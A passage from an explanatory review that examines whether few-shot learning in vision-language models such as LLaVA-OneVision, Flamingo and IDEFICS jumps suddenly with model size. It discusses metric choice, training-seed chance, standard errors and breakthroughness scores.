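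Huang, Zhu and colleagues then asked whether the demonstrations had contained too little information. Using versions of the models trained to reason before answering, they added step-by-step reasoning, written by the model itself, to each demonstration. This rarely helped. On M³CoT, a set of questions that take several steps, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO scored 73.5% without demonstrations, 69.0% with one and 63.4% with eight. They also removed demonstrations whose reasoning led to a wrong answer, and gave the model correct explanations to work from. In the two models for which they list these results, these changes never raised or lowered a score by more than 2.5 points.

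So the models were largely insensitive to the quality of the demonstrations. But every one of these tasks can be answered without demonstrations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues distinguish questions with a clear answer from tasks such as Operator Induction and fast binding, which have no definite answer without examples, and they test only the first kind. If a model can already answer a science question, a few other science questions give it little to learn, and it can reasonably ignore them.

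Their results therefore tell us little about whether a model can learn something new from a prompt. At least one model can, since LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 98.7% on fast binding. The ordinary-question results do show that scores on such questions normally stay flat as examples are added, whatever the model's size, and that these questions are unsuitable for finding a threshold.

### Whether shrinking the backbone harms seeing

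Li and colleagues suggested that perception in LLaVA-OneVision may depend mainly on the vision module, which is the same size in all three models. Endo and Yeung-Levy tested this idea in *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025). They used the LLaVA-OneVision design with Qwen3 backbones of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, and kept the kind of encoder and the image data the same.

Going from 8B to 0.6B parameters lowered scores most on tasks that depend on seeing. Scores fell by 48% on grounding (locating a described object in an image) and by 38% on NIGHTS, a test of which images look most alike. Scores on tests of knowledge and general question answering fell much less.

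These tasks could still require some reasoning about the image, so Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two models. The first described everything in the image that was relevant to the question, and the second answered the question from that description alone. Shrinking the first model's backbone from 8B to 0.6B lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on the kinds of task it had trained on, and by 7 points on MMStar, a separate benchmark. Shrinking the second model lowered accuracy by about as much. A small backbone is therefore worse at extracting information from an image, even when the encoder stays the same size.

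This could easily be the cause of some of the 0.5B LLaVA-OneVision model's failures. It is most plausible on Fast Matching, where the model has to compare two photographs, because judging similarity was one of the abilities that suffered most. It is less plausible on fast binding, because Endo and Yeung-Levy's smallest model still classified photographs from ImageNet very well, and MiniImageNet is drawn from ImageNet. However, ImageNet also made up a large part of that model's training data. Their results don't explain the difference between 7B and 72B, because their largest backbone has 8 billion parameters.

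Better training can make up for some of the lost size. Endo and Yeung-Levy trained their small models on image tasks and general captions, then trained them to describe the details that matter for a given question. On familiar kinds of task, the 0.6B model reached 82.8% after this last step, while a 1.7B model without it reached 80.3%. An 8B model did the reasoning in both cases. A large model can also see badly. When Xu and colleagues asked IDEFICS-80B to find specific information in images full of text, it answered at most 3 of 200 questions correctly. The much smaller but newer IDEFICS2-8B answered 30 correctly.

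Endo and Yeung-Levy ran no few-shot tests in these experiments, but their two-step method would suit such tests well. A LLaVA-OneVision model could first describe each image in an operator prompt separately, and its backbone could then solve the puzzle from those descriptions. If the 7B model did well this way but badly with the images themselves, that would suggest it can see the digits and learn the operator but has trouble handling many images in one prompt. If it did well only with error-free descriptions, that would suggest it has trouble seeing the digits. If it failed even with error-free descriptions, that would suggest it has trouble learning the operator or doing the arithmetic. A prompt that names the operator could check the arithmetic.

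## Telling a sudden jump from a gradual rise

Small improvements at several steps can add up to what looks like a sudden jump, so the gap between LLaVA-OneVision's 7B and 72B models could come from steady progress. It could also come partly from chance, either in the test questions or in the training of the models.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task takes five steps, and an answer earns credit only if every step is right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

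| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All five succeed | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Performance on each step improves by the same amount from one model to the next, but the overall score rises by 14 points and then by 42. On tasks with more steps, the score stays flat for longer and then climbs more steeply.

The argument starts from the observation that a language model's error on individual tokens usually falls smoothly with size. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0, then

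loss = (N/c)^α,  p = exp(−(N/c)^α),  accuracy on an answer of T tokens ≈ p^T.

The expected number of wrong tokens is about T(1 − p), which changes smoothly. The same models can therefore appear to improve abruptly under one metric and gradually under the other. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of published curves.

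"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make a gradual rise look sudden. Four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two demonstrations. Accuracy on four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. But when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. Adding test questions also helped reveal the gradual rise, because even the small models then scored above chance.

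A small test set can miss a weak ability entirely. The small model in the table above would solve about two puzzles out of 60 on average, and none about 15% of the time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that estimates such low success rates much more finely and makes them predictable from small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Some of these jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

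Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in three vision experiments. In the first, small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs rebuilt with less than a fixed error jumped suddenly. In the second, transformers classified images of handwritten characters after reading sequences of characters paired with their labels. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with size, but the share of sequences with every image right seemed to jump. The third experiment produced the same effect with convolutional networks and handwritten digits. These experiments show how a metric can create a jump, but the networks were tiny and trained for the task, so the results don't show whether a metric created one in any large multimodal model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models may still have emergent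 abilities.

### What this means for the image tasks

The answers in VL-ICL Bench are mostly a word or a short number, so counting wrong tokens would reveal little. But an operator puzzle has several hidden steps, and these can distort the few-shot gain as well as accuracy. Suppose demonstrations raise the chance of choosing the right operator from 33% to 90% in both a small and a large model. If the small model gets everything else (reading the digits, pairing the images, doing the sum) right 30% of the time and the large one 90%, the small model gains 17 points and the large one 51, even though both have learned the same thing from the prompt.

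Fast binding, the test with invented names, has fewer steps and only two permitted names. All-or-nothing scoring can still produce a threshold if a model prefers one name. Say a model's preference for "dax" adds 2 to the log-odds of that name on every question, and the demonstrations add 1 to the log-odds of the correct name. The model then says "dax" every time and scores 50%. It would still score 50% if the demonstrations added 1.9, but 100% if they added 2.1. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the change would be less sharp.

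The 7B model's constant 50% accuracy on Fast Matching could hide gradual progress of this kind, which would show up in the average log-odds of the correct answer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring every model size by both accuracy and a continuous score, using the smaller models' continuous scores to predict where accuracy should jump, and checking the prediction. If the continuous score also jumps, the choice of metric cannot explain the jump.

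Averaging scores over easy and hard questions can also mislead, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking at the two groups separately. Scoring the operator puzzles separately for addition, subtraction and multiplication would show whether demonstrations lead a model to do more than always add.

The original score can still be valid when another metric gives a smooth curve. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastering the task. A five-digit sum with four correct digits is still wrong, so someone who needs the answer will notice a large change in how often all five are right, even though the smooth measure is more useful for forecasting.

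### Thresholds under continuous measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied that some thresholds remain when the metric is continuous. They trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted accuracy on 12 datasets against pre-training loss instead of size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens gave many points along each curve.

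Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight datasets, accuracy rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and math word problems, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, with the probability of the correct option. This continuous measure also stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that the early improvement was not learning. For a question with four options, their version is

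Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the model's probability for option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average if the four options are correct equally often. One that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither uses the question at all, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

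Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. A smooth curve that stays worse than chance doesn't show that there is no threshold. The probability of the correct answer can also mislead if the probabilities of wrong answers rise with it. For the image tasks, the log-odds of right against wrong answers is therefore a better measure than the probability of the right answer alone.

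These results support a threshold more than they support a leap, because after the tipping point performance climbed gradually. They also change what a size threshold means. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where α is now positive and L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. A tipping point at loss η then corresponds to a model size of

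N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one, so a threshold "between 7B and 72B" would hold only for a given amount and quality of training.

Plotting the LLaVA-OneVision results against loss would show whether size matters beyond its effect on the loss. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different training texts aren't comparable, and Qwen2's 0.5B model was trained on a different text collection than the larger two, so the plot would require measuring all three on the same held-out text. Text loss may not be the right axis for learning from images, so loss on held-out documents that mix text and images would also be worth trying.

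Later work mostly supports parts of both views. Berti and colleagues find that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still jumps under other metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, while others appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations during training. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms.

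### Chance in training

A family such as LLaVA-OneVision has one published model per size. Two models with the same design and data can differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that this randomness can determine whether a model has an ability at all.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated this at each model size with 200 random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some models handled the longer numbers and others failed. Models with one layer always failed. With three or more layers, some runs succeeded, and the share of successes grew gradually with size. A researcher with one run per size could see a sudden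 jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in larger language models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained each model with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the 0.5B models split into a group near 0% accuracy, which had not learned to give a valid answer, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B models consistently scored around or above 25%, but they had five passes through the data and the 0.5B models only two, so size may not explain the whole difference. For the 0.5B models, the clusters also appeared in a continuous loss on the test questions, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

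Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced such abilities through the training of Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. In each successful run, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

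The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. This is evidence that the mechanism changed, as the stricter definition of emergence requires.

This result reconciles sudden learning with gradual scaling, because each model may acquire an ability abruptly while the share of models that acquire it before training ends rises smoothly with size. Suppose 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones succeed. With one run per size, there is about a 40% chance that only the large model succeeds, which would look like a threshold between medium and large. There is the same chance that only the small model fails, which would look like a threshold between small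 and medium.

These experiments used text or synthetic data and much smaller models than LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and they don't show that the 7B model's failure at fast binding was bad luck. But if half of training runs succeeded at each size, a single pair of models would show failure at 7B and success at 72B a quarter of the time. Test results from one 7B model can't rule out this kind of chance difference, however precise they are.

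### Which number to compare

Researchers can sum up a shot curve by its peak accuracy (the best score at any number of shots, including none), by its ICL efficiency (the area between the curve and the zero-shot line) or simply by the few-shot gain at eight shots. On Interleaved Operator Induction, where each digit has its own image, the three give quite different pictures:

| Measure | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
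|---|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy | 13.3 | 38.3 | 47.8 |
| ICL efficiency | −8.5 | −17.7 | 2.8 |
| Few-shot gain at eight shots | −11.7 | −17.8 | +9.4 |

*Calculated from the scores of Zong and colleagues.*

Peak accuracy hides the harm that demonstrations did to the 7B model, because that model scored highest with no demonstrations. It also favours scores that are high by chance. Efficiency uses the whole curve, but it has a floor because accuracy can't fall below zero. The lowest possible efficiency was −13.3 for the 0.5B model and −38.3 for the 7B model, so the smallest model looks less harmed partly because it had less accuracy to lose. The gain has the same floor, but it is easier to interpret and its uncertainty is easier to calculate.

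To find out whether in-context learning grows with size, the quantity to compare is the difference between two gains:

(72B with k shots − 72B with none) − (7B with k shots − 7B with none).

Few-shot accuracy includes what a model can already do without demonstrations, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned more from them. On TextOCR, the reading task, the 72B model leads the 7B model by 9.5 points with no demonstrations and by 7 points with eight, so it gains 2.5 points less from the demonstrations.

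A clear gain in one model and no clear gain in the other also isn't enough to show a sudden jump, because the two gains might be almost equal, with one just above the level of detection and the other just below. On Operator Induction, which puts both digits in one image, a single demonstration adds 42 points for the 72B model and 10 for the 7B, with standard errors of 8 and 9 points (calculated below). The difference of 32 points has a standard error of 12, so the gain fairly clearly grows with size. But it is unclear whether the 7B model gains at all, so it is also unclear whether this task has a threshold.

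Interpreting the difference between gains still requires the controls for answer format and perception. A model that reads digits better can gain more without being better at learning from demonstrations, as in the example with hidden steps.

### How certain the interleaved result is

The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score would vary from one random set of questions to another. For accuracy A on n independent questions, it is √(A(1 − A)/n). With 60 questions, the 72B model's zero-shot score of 38.3% has a standard error of 6.3 points, and its eight-shot score of 47.8% has a standard error of 6.4 points. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is √(6.3² + 6.4²), or 9.0 points. About 95% of the time, the true difference lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

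| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B: eight shots against none | +9.4 | 9.0 | −8 to +27 |
| 7B: eight shots against none | −17.8 | 8.2 | −34 to −2 |
| Eight shots: 72B against 7B | +27.2 | 8.3 | +11 to +43 |

*In percentage points, with 60 questions treated as independent.*

Both models started at 38.3%. The 72B model rose 9.4 points and the smaller model fell 17.8, so about two thirds of the 27-point gap between them comes from the smaller model's fall. The gap is more than three times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 72B model's rise is only about the size of its standard error, so its true gain could easily be zero.

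The individual runs make the rise look weaker still. Zong and colleagues report the 72B model's eight-shot score as 47.78 ± 10.03 over three random seeds. With 60 puzzles, the three runs must have had 23, 26 and 37 correct answers. The model got 23 right without demonstrations, so one run gained nothing, another gained three puzzles and the third gained 14. The 7B model's runs must have had 11, 12 and 14 right. Its best run is well below the 72B model's worst, so the difference between the sizes doesn't depend on a lucky set of demonstrations.

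Sampling error is much less of a concern for fast binding. With five pictures per name and 200 questions, the 49-point gap between the 7B and 72B models has a standard error of less than 4 points.

The 60 puzzles aren't fully independent, because they use only 20 pairs of digits, each with three operators. If a model tends to get all three puzzles from a pair right or all three wrong, the test is less informative than 60 independent puzzles would be. If this always happened, the test would be only as informative as 20 independent puzzles, and every standard error would be 1.7 times larger. The gap between the sizes would then be just under twice its standard error.

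Grouping the puzzles into pairs can also make a score more certain. A model that always adds gets one puzzle right in every pair, and occasionally the other by coincidence, so its score would vary by only two or three points from one set of pairs to another. If the 72B model does this without demonstrations, the standard error of its gain falls to about 7 points, still too large to tell whether the gain is real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples related questions as whole groups, and the same method would work for digit pairs.

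### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. In fact, every model answered the same puzzles, with and without demonstrations. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the answers to each puzzle. Let b be the number of puzzles that a model gets right only with demonstrations, and c the number that it gets right only without them. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

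√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

A gain of six puzzles out of 60, or 10 points, is close to the 72B model's average. If demonstrations corrected six answers and spoiled none, the standard error is 3.9 points and the gain is fairly convincing. If they corrected 16 and spoiled ten, the standard error is 8.4 points and the same gain could easily be chance. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth, but we could from the saved answers.

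Pairing matters even more for the difference between two gains. This difference involves four uncertain scores, so treating them as independent gives it a standard error of 12 points on the interleaved task. But the 7B and 72B models both solved 23 puzzles without demonstrations. If both answered every puzzle by adding, they solved the same 23. Their zero-shot scores would then cancel on every puzzle, and the standard error would fall back to about 8 points.

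*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers comparing models report these paired differences and their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Wang's finding that paired analysis is several times more powerful in some cases, and Messing's finding that reported standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small.

### What more seeds can and cannot add

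Zong and colleagues' three seeds vary the demonstrations but not the questions or the trained models. Roughly, the uncertainty in an average score has three parts:

variance ≈ V_training/R + V_questions/n + V_demonstrations/s,

for R training runs per size, n independent questions and s draws of demonstrations. More draws shrink only the last part. With a hundred seeds, the experiment would still have 60 puzzles and one 7B model.

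Counting the three runs as 180 separate puzzles would also be wrong. It would cut the standard error of the 72B model's gain from 9.0 to 5.2 points and make the gain look nearly significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

The ± figures describe how far the runs spread around their average, not how uncertain that average is. The standard error of the 72B model's average is about 7 points, but this estimate is very rough because it comes from only three runs. More seeds would help, because the choice of demonstrations clearly affects this model's score.

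If scores with and without demonstrations were independent, a test would need about 430 puzzles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 9.4 points. Two single digits and three operators allow only 300 possible puzzles, so researchers could extend the task to larger numbers or compare scores on the same puzzles with and without demonstrations. If those paired scores had a correlation of 0.5 across puzzles, about 215 puzzles would be enough.

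The sources of uncertainty that matter depend on the claim. Testing more questions and more draws of demonstrations is enough to show that this particular 72B model beats this particular 7B model. But showing that 7B models can't learn the task under this training recipe requires training several of them.

### Why three sizes are too few

Even with perfect measurements, three sizes leave the shape of the curve open. On fast binding, an early step, a late step and a steady rise would all fit the scores at 7B and 72B, and would differ only at sizes that the family lacks:

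| Possible shape | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 10 billion parameters | 50 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Step at 50 billion parameters | 50 | 50 | 50 | 98 |
| Steady rise with each doubling in size | 50 | 64 | 81 | 98 |

*Hypothetical accuracy on fast binding, in per cent.*

The score that BIG-Bench uses to detect leaps can't help either. This score, called breakthroughness, divides the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring sizes. If y₁, y₂, … are the scores from the smallest model to the largest, it is

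B = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²),

with a plus sign if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. In a family with many sizes and one leap, most steps are small, so the median is small and B is large. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100 and B = 85/10 = 8.5. That is well below the score of 100 that Schaeffer and colleagues required in their analysis of BIG-Bench, although the last step looks like a leap.

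Three model sizes give only two steps, so the median squared step is the average of the two squared steps. If performance doesn't change at first and then rises by D, the score is D/√(D²/2) = 1.41. If it rises by D/2 twice, the score is D/(D/2) = 2. A sudden jump therefore scores lower than a steady rise, and no set of three results can score above 2. BIG-Bench also has a measure of steady improvement, called linearity, which uses the mean squared step instead of the median, so the two measures are identical when there are only two steps.

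Breakthroughness does not reliably separate jumps from gradual rises in the LLaVA-OneVision results. Fast binding has the clearest jump of any task, but at the largest number of shots its accuracy has a breakthroughness of 1.63, lower than the 1.97 for Interleaved Operator Induction. Accuracy on Interleaved Operator Induction at eight shots rises in almost a straight line, by 19 points from 0.5B to 7B and by 27 from 7B to 72B. Zong and colleagues chose this task as a leading example of a threshold, but it looks like one only when compared with chance or with the scores without demonstrations.

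With a fourth model size, breakthroughness becomes usable but still isn't reliable. Four models that score 50%, 50%, 50% and 98% have infinite breakthroughness, because the median step is zero. If the middle two score 51% and 49% instead, breakthroughness drops to about 25. Differences that small are well within the noise of a test with 200 questions. Plotting the scores with error bars and comparing a step with a gradual curve is a better test.

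### Where to add sizes

For testing fast binding, the most useful new models are those with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The first two could have backbones of about 14 and 32 billion parameters, sizes that exist in the Qwen3 series. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 64% at 14B would be four standard errors above chance, so the existing test could distinguish a steady rise from a late step. If the 14B model scored at chance and the 32B model scored nearly perfectly, the change would occur within a 2.3-fold increase in size. Testing a model of about 20 billion parameters would then narrow that range.

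Someone who could train models of any size would do better to space them evenly by ratio. Three new models, at about 13, 22 and 40 billion parameters, would divide the gap into steps of 1.8 times. A rise that happens entirely between two neighbouring sizes would still look like a jump, so testing more sizes can narrow the range in which the rise occurs but can't prove that it is instantaneous. Models larger than 72B would add little on this task, since the score is already close to 100%.

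In counting, by contrast, even the 0.5B model gains from demonstrations. Models at 1.5B and 3B would be more useful here because they could show whether the gain grows steadily from the smallest size. Any threshold for the operator puzzles could also lie below 7B, but locating it would require more puzzles as well as new model sizes.

Some of the training budget should go to repeated runs at the same size, especially on either side of an apparent jump. If five separately trained 7B models all failed at fast binding, it would be unlikely that more than about 45% of training runs at that size succeed. An option that uses less compute is to keep the finished backbone and repeat only the image training with new seeds. This would show how much the results depend on chance in the image training, but not in the backbone's training.

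## What other model families show

Wu and colleagues trained one model design at six sizes, twice as many as LLaVA-OneVision has, and tested each with and without demonstrations. They write that in-context learning "emerges with model scaling", but the few-shot gains they report grow gradually. Gains also grow gradually in Flamingo, an older family. Other families tested on VL-ICL Bench show no consistent size effect, and some 7- and 8-billion-parameter models do well on a task that LLaVA-OneVision-7B fails.

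### Six sizes trained from scratch

The six models activate between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token. Each is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active at a time. The smallest model has 11 layers and a width of 640, and the largest has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Wu and colleagues trained all six on the same text and multimodal data, with the same batch size. They lowered the learning rate as the models grew, from 0.0026 to 0.0003. The multimodal data included documents that mix text and images, which resemble few-shot prompts.

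They tested the models with zero, one and three demonstrations on 23 benchmarks of ordinary questions about images. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model could not give an invalid answer. Open-ended answers had to match the answer key exactly. Their main analysis leaves out ScienceQA and LogicVista, two benchmarks on which the models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

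| | 71M | 128M | 340M | 590M | 874M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no demonstrations, 21 benchmarks | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Gain with one demonstration | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Gain with three demonstrations | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Three-shot gain on the 5 spatial benchmarks | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Three-shot gain on the other 16 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
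| Three-shot gain on all 23 benchmarks | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

*In percentage points, calculated from the scores of Wu and colleagues.*

The three-shot gain on the 21 benchmarks rises from about zero to 2.4 points over a 42-fold increase in model size, with a small dip at 590 million parameters. It never changes by more than a point between neighbouring sizes. The total rise is small compared with the differences between benchmarks. If we treat the 21 benchmarks as a sample, the gain has a standard error of about 0.6 points for the smallest model and 1.1 for the largest. The difference between those two gains is 2.5 points, about twice its standard error. This is fair evidence that the gain grows with size, but the data are too noisy to show where the growth begins.

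The 71-million-parameter model's average gain of zero depends heavily on one benchmark. Three demonstrations lowered this model's score on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 52.3% to 42.3%. Without that benchmark, its average gain would be half a point. This model, the smallest, improved on 15 of the 21 benchmarks, though mostly by very little, and the 3-billion-parameter model improved on 16.

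Restoring the two excluded benchmarks changes the results more. The smallest model then gains 2.3 points, as much as the 590-million-parameter model, and the 128-million-parameter model gains more than either. The smallest model's score rose from 0.0% with no examples to 30.2% with three on ScienceQA, and from 0.9% to 23.2% on LogicVista. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model could reach similar scores by guessing once it had learned to finish with an answer. Wu and colleagues left the two benchmarks out because the models' written reasoning was unstable without examples, which is sensible if the aim is to exclude format learning. But their statement that examples bring the smallest model no measurable benefit holds only for the benchmarks they kept.

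### Where the growth comes from

Most of the growth is in spatial reasoning, such as judging where objects are relative to each other. On the other 16 benchmarks, the gain varies between −0.2 and 1.3 points with no clear trend. One spatial benchmark, OmniSpatial, contributes almost half of the largest model's spatial gain. Every model scores between 20% and 24% on it with no demonstrations, but with three, scores rise steadily with model size, from 22% to 37%. The examples may teach the larger models how to approach the questions, or they may correct a bias toward certain answer options. Wu and colleagues did not shuffle the labels, so their results can't separate these explanations.

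With 21 benchmarks, it is not surprising that one appears to show a threshold. On MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, the gain stays within a point of zero for the five smaller models and then reaches 9.5 points at 3 billion parameters. Part of that jump comes from the 3-billion model's unusually low starting score of 50.4%. A researcher who had tested only MME could have reported an abrupt emergence between 874 million and 3 billion parameters.

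Demonstrations lowered some scores. The largest model's score fell from 41.2% to 38.4% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, and from 34.1% to 23.7% on CountBench, which requires counting. Wu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations help with the structure of a question but not with fine visual detail. Lower image resolution may also explain the drops, because images had a smaller token allowance in few-shot prompts. This would lower the score of a model that can read small text more than that of one that can't, so the test may understate how much the gain from demonstrations grows with model size. A zero-shot run with the smaller allowance would give a fairer baseline.

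Small models also had little ability for demonstrations to build on. Without demonstrations, the 71-million-parameter model scored 27.8% on MMStar, 27.1% on MMBench and 25.8% on AI2D, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model can't extract the relevant facts from an image, three solved examples won't help it answer, even if it can learn from examples in general. The 71-million-parameter model's failure to improve with more demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that it can't learn from a prompt.

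The gain also depends on how much training a model has had. In the models up to 340 million parameters, the curves for zero, one and three shots overlapped throughout training. In the two largest, a gap opened and widened as training went on. Wu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with three different amounts of multimodal data, between 25 and 75 billion tokens. In all three cases, its gain trended upward during training, though it fluctuated from one saved copy to the next. A test halfway through training would have found a smaller gain at the same size. This fits Du and colleagues' view that an ability depends on how far training has reduced a model's loss, and that size is only one way of reducing it.

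All 23 benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer without examples. The results suggest that examples help larger models more on such questions, but they provide little evidence about learning a new word or an unstated rule.

### Flamingo at three sizes

Flamingo was an early success at learning from image examples. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built three models with 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters on top of language models with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion. They froze both the language model and the vision encoder, which was the same at every size, and trained new layers in between. A component of fixed size condensed each image or video into 64 tokens. The spacing of the new layers changed with size, with one before every layer of the smallest language model, every fourth layer of the middle one and every seventh layer of the largest.

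They tested the models on 16 image and video benchmarks for captioning and question answering, and used demonstrations on 15 of them. Their zero-shot prompts contained two examples from the task with the images removed. These examples already showed the answer format, so learning the format should account for less of the gains below than usual.

| Average gain | 3B | 9B | 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benchmarks, 4 shots | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
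| 15 benchmarks, 32 shots | 10.1 | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| 9 question-answering benchmarks, 32 shots | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Hateful Memes alone, 32 shots | 2.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

*Calculated from the scores of Alayrac and colleagues. The benchmarks use different measures, so the averages are only a rough guide.*

The smallest model improved on all 15 benchmarks with 32 demonstrations, so any threshold for this kind of gain lies below 3 billion parameters. The gain then grows slowly with model size. Slightly more than half of the growth between 9B and 80B comes from Hateful Memes, a test of recognising hateful combinations of picture and text. The largest model started well below the other two on this benchmark (46.4, against 53.7 and 57.0). Without it, the average gains with 32 demonstrations are 10.6, 11.1 and 12.2 points for the 3B, 9B and 80B models.

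Going from 4 to 32 shots raised the plain average by 5.3 points for the 3B model, 4.5 for the 9B and 4.8 for the 80B, so the largest model's advantage comes from the first four demonstrations. This doesn't support the claim by Alayrac and colleagues that the largest model makes better use of larger numbers of shots.

In the Flamingo models, training data mattered about as much as size. The models were trained partly on 43 million web pages that mixed images and text. When Alayrac and colleagues trained a 3B model without those pages, its four-shot score fell from 70.7 to 53.4, on a scale where 100 matches the best specially trained models of the time. Going from the 3B model to the 80B adds about 15 points on the same scale and the same five benchmarks. The comparison is inexact because the 3B models in the data experiment had a shorter training run, and both results are few-shot scores,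 not gains from adding examples.

### Larger and smaller siblings on VL-ICL Bench

Zong and colleagues tested two sizes of several other model families on the same tasks as LLaVA-OneVision. These families include IDEFICS, an open family modelled on Flamingo, and VILA, whose design is closer to LLaVA-OneVision's. The paper does not discuss how the two sizes in each family compare, but readers can compare them using the tables.

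| Gain at most shots | IDEFICS 9B | IDEFICS 80B | VILA 2.7B | VILA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | +59.2 | +62.5 | +42.0 | +37.3 |
| Fast Matching | 0.0 | +25.6 | not given | +49.9 |
| Operator Induction | −0.6 | +2.8 | −5.0 | −20.0 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | −10.0 | −5.0 | −1.7 | −15.0 |
| CLEVR counting | +27.2 | +32.4 | +29.8 | +30.8 |
| TextOCR | +11.5 | +3.5 | +18.0 | +2.2 |

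*In percentage points, calculated from the scores of Zong and colleagues.*

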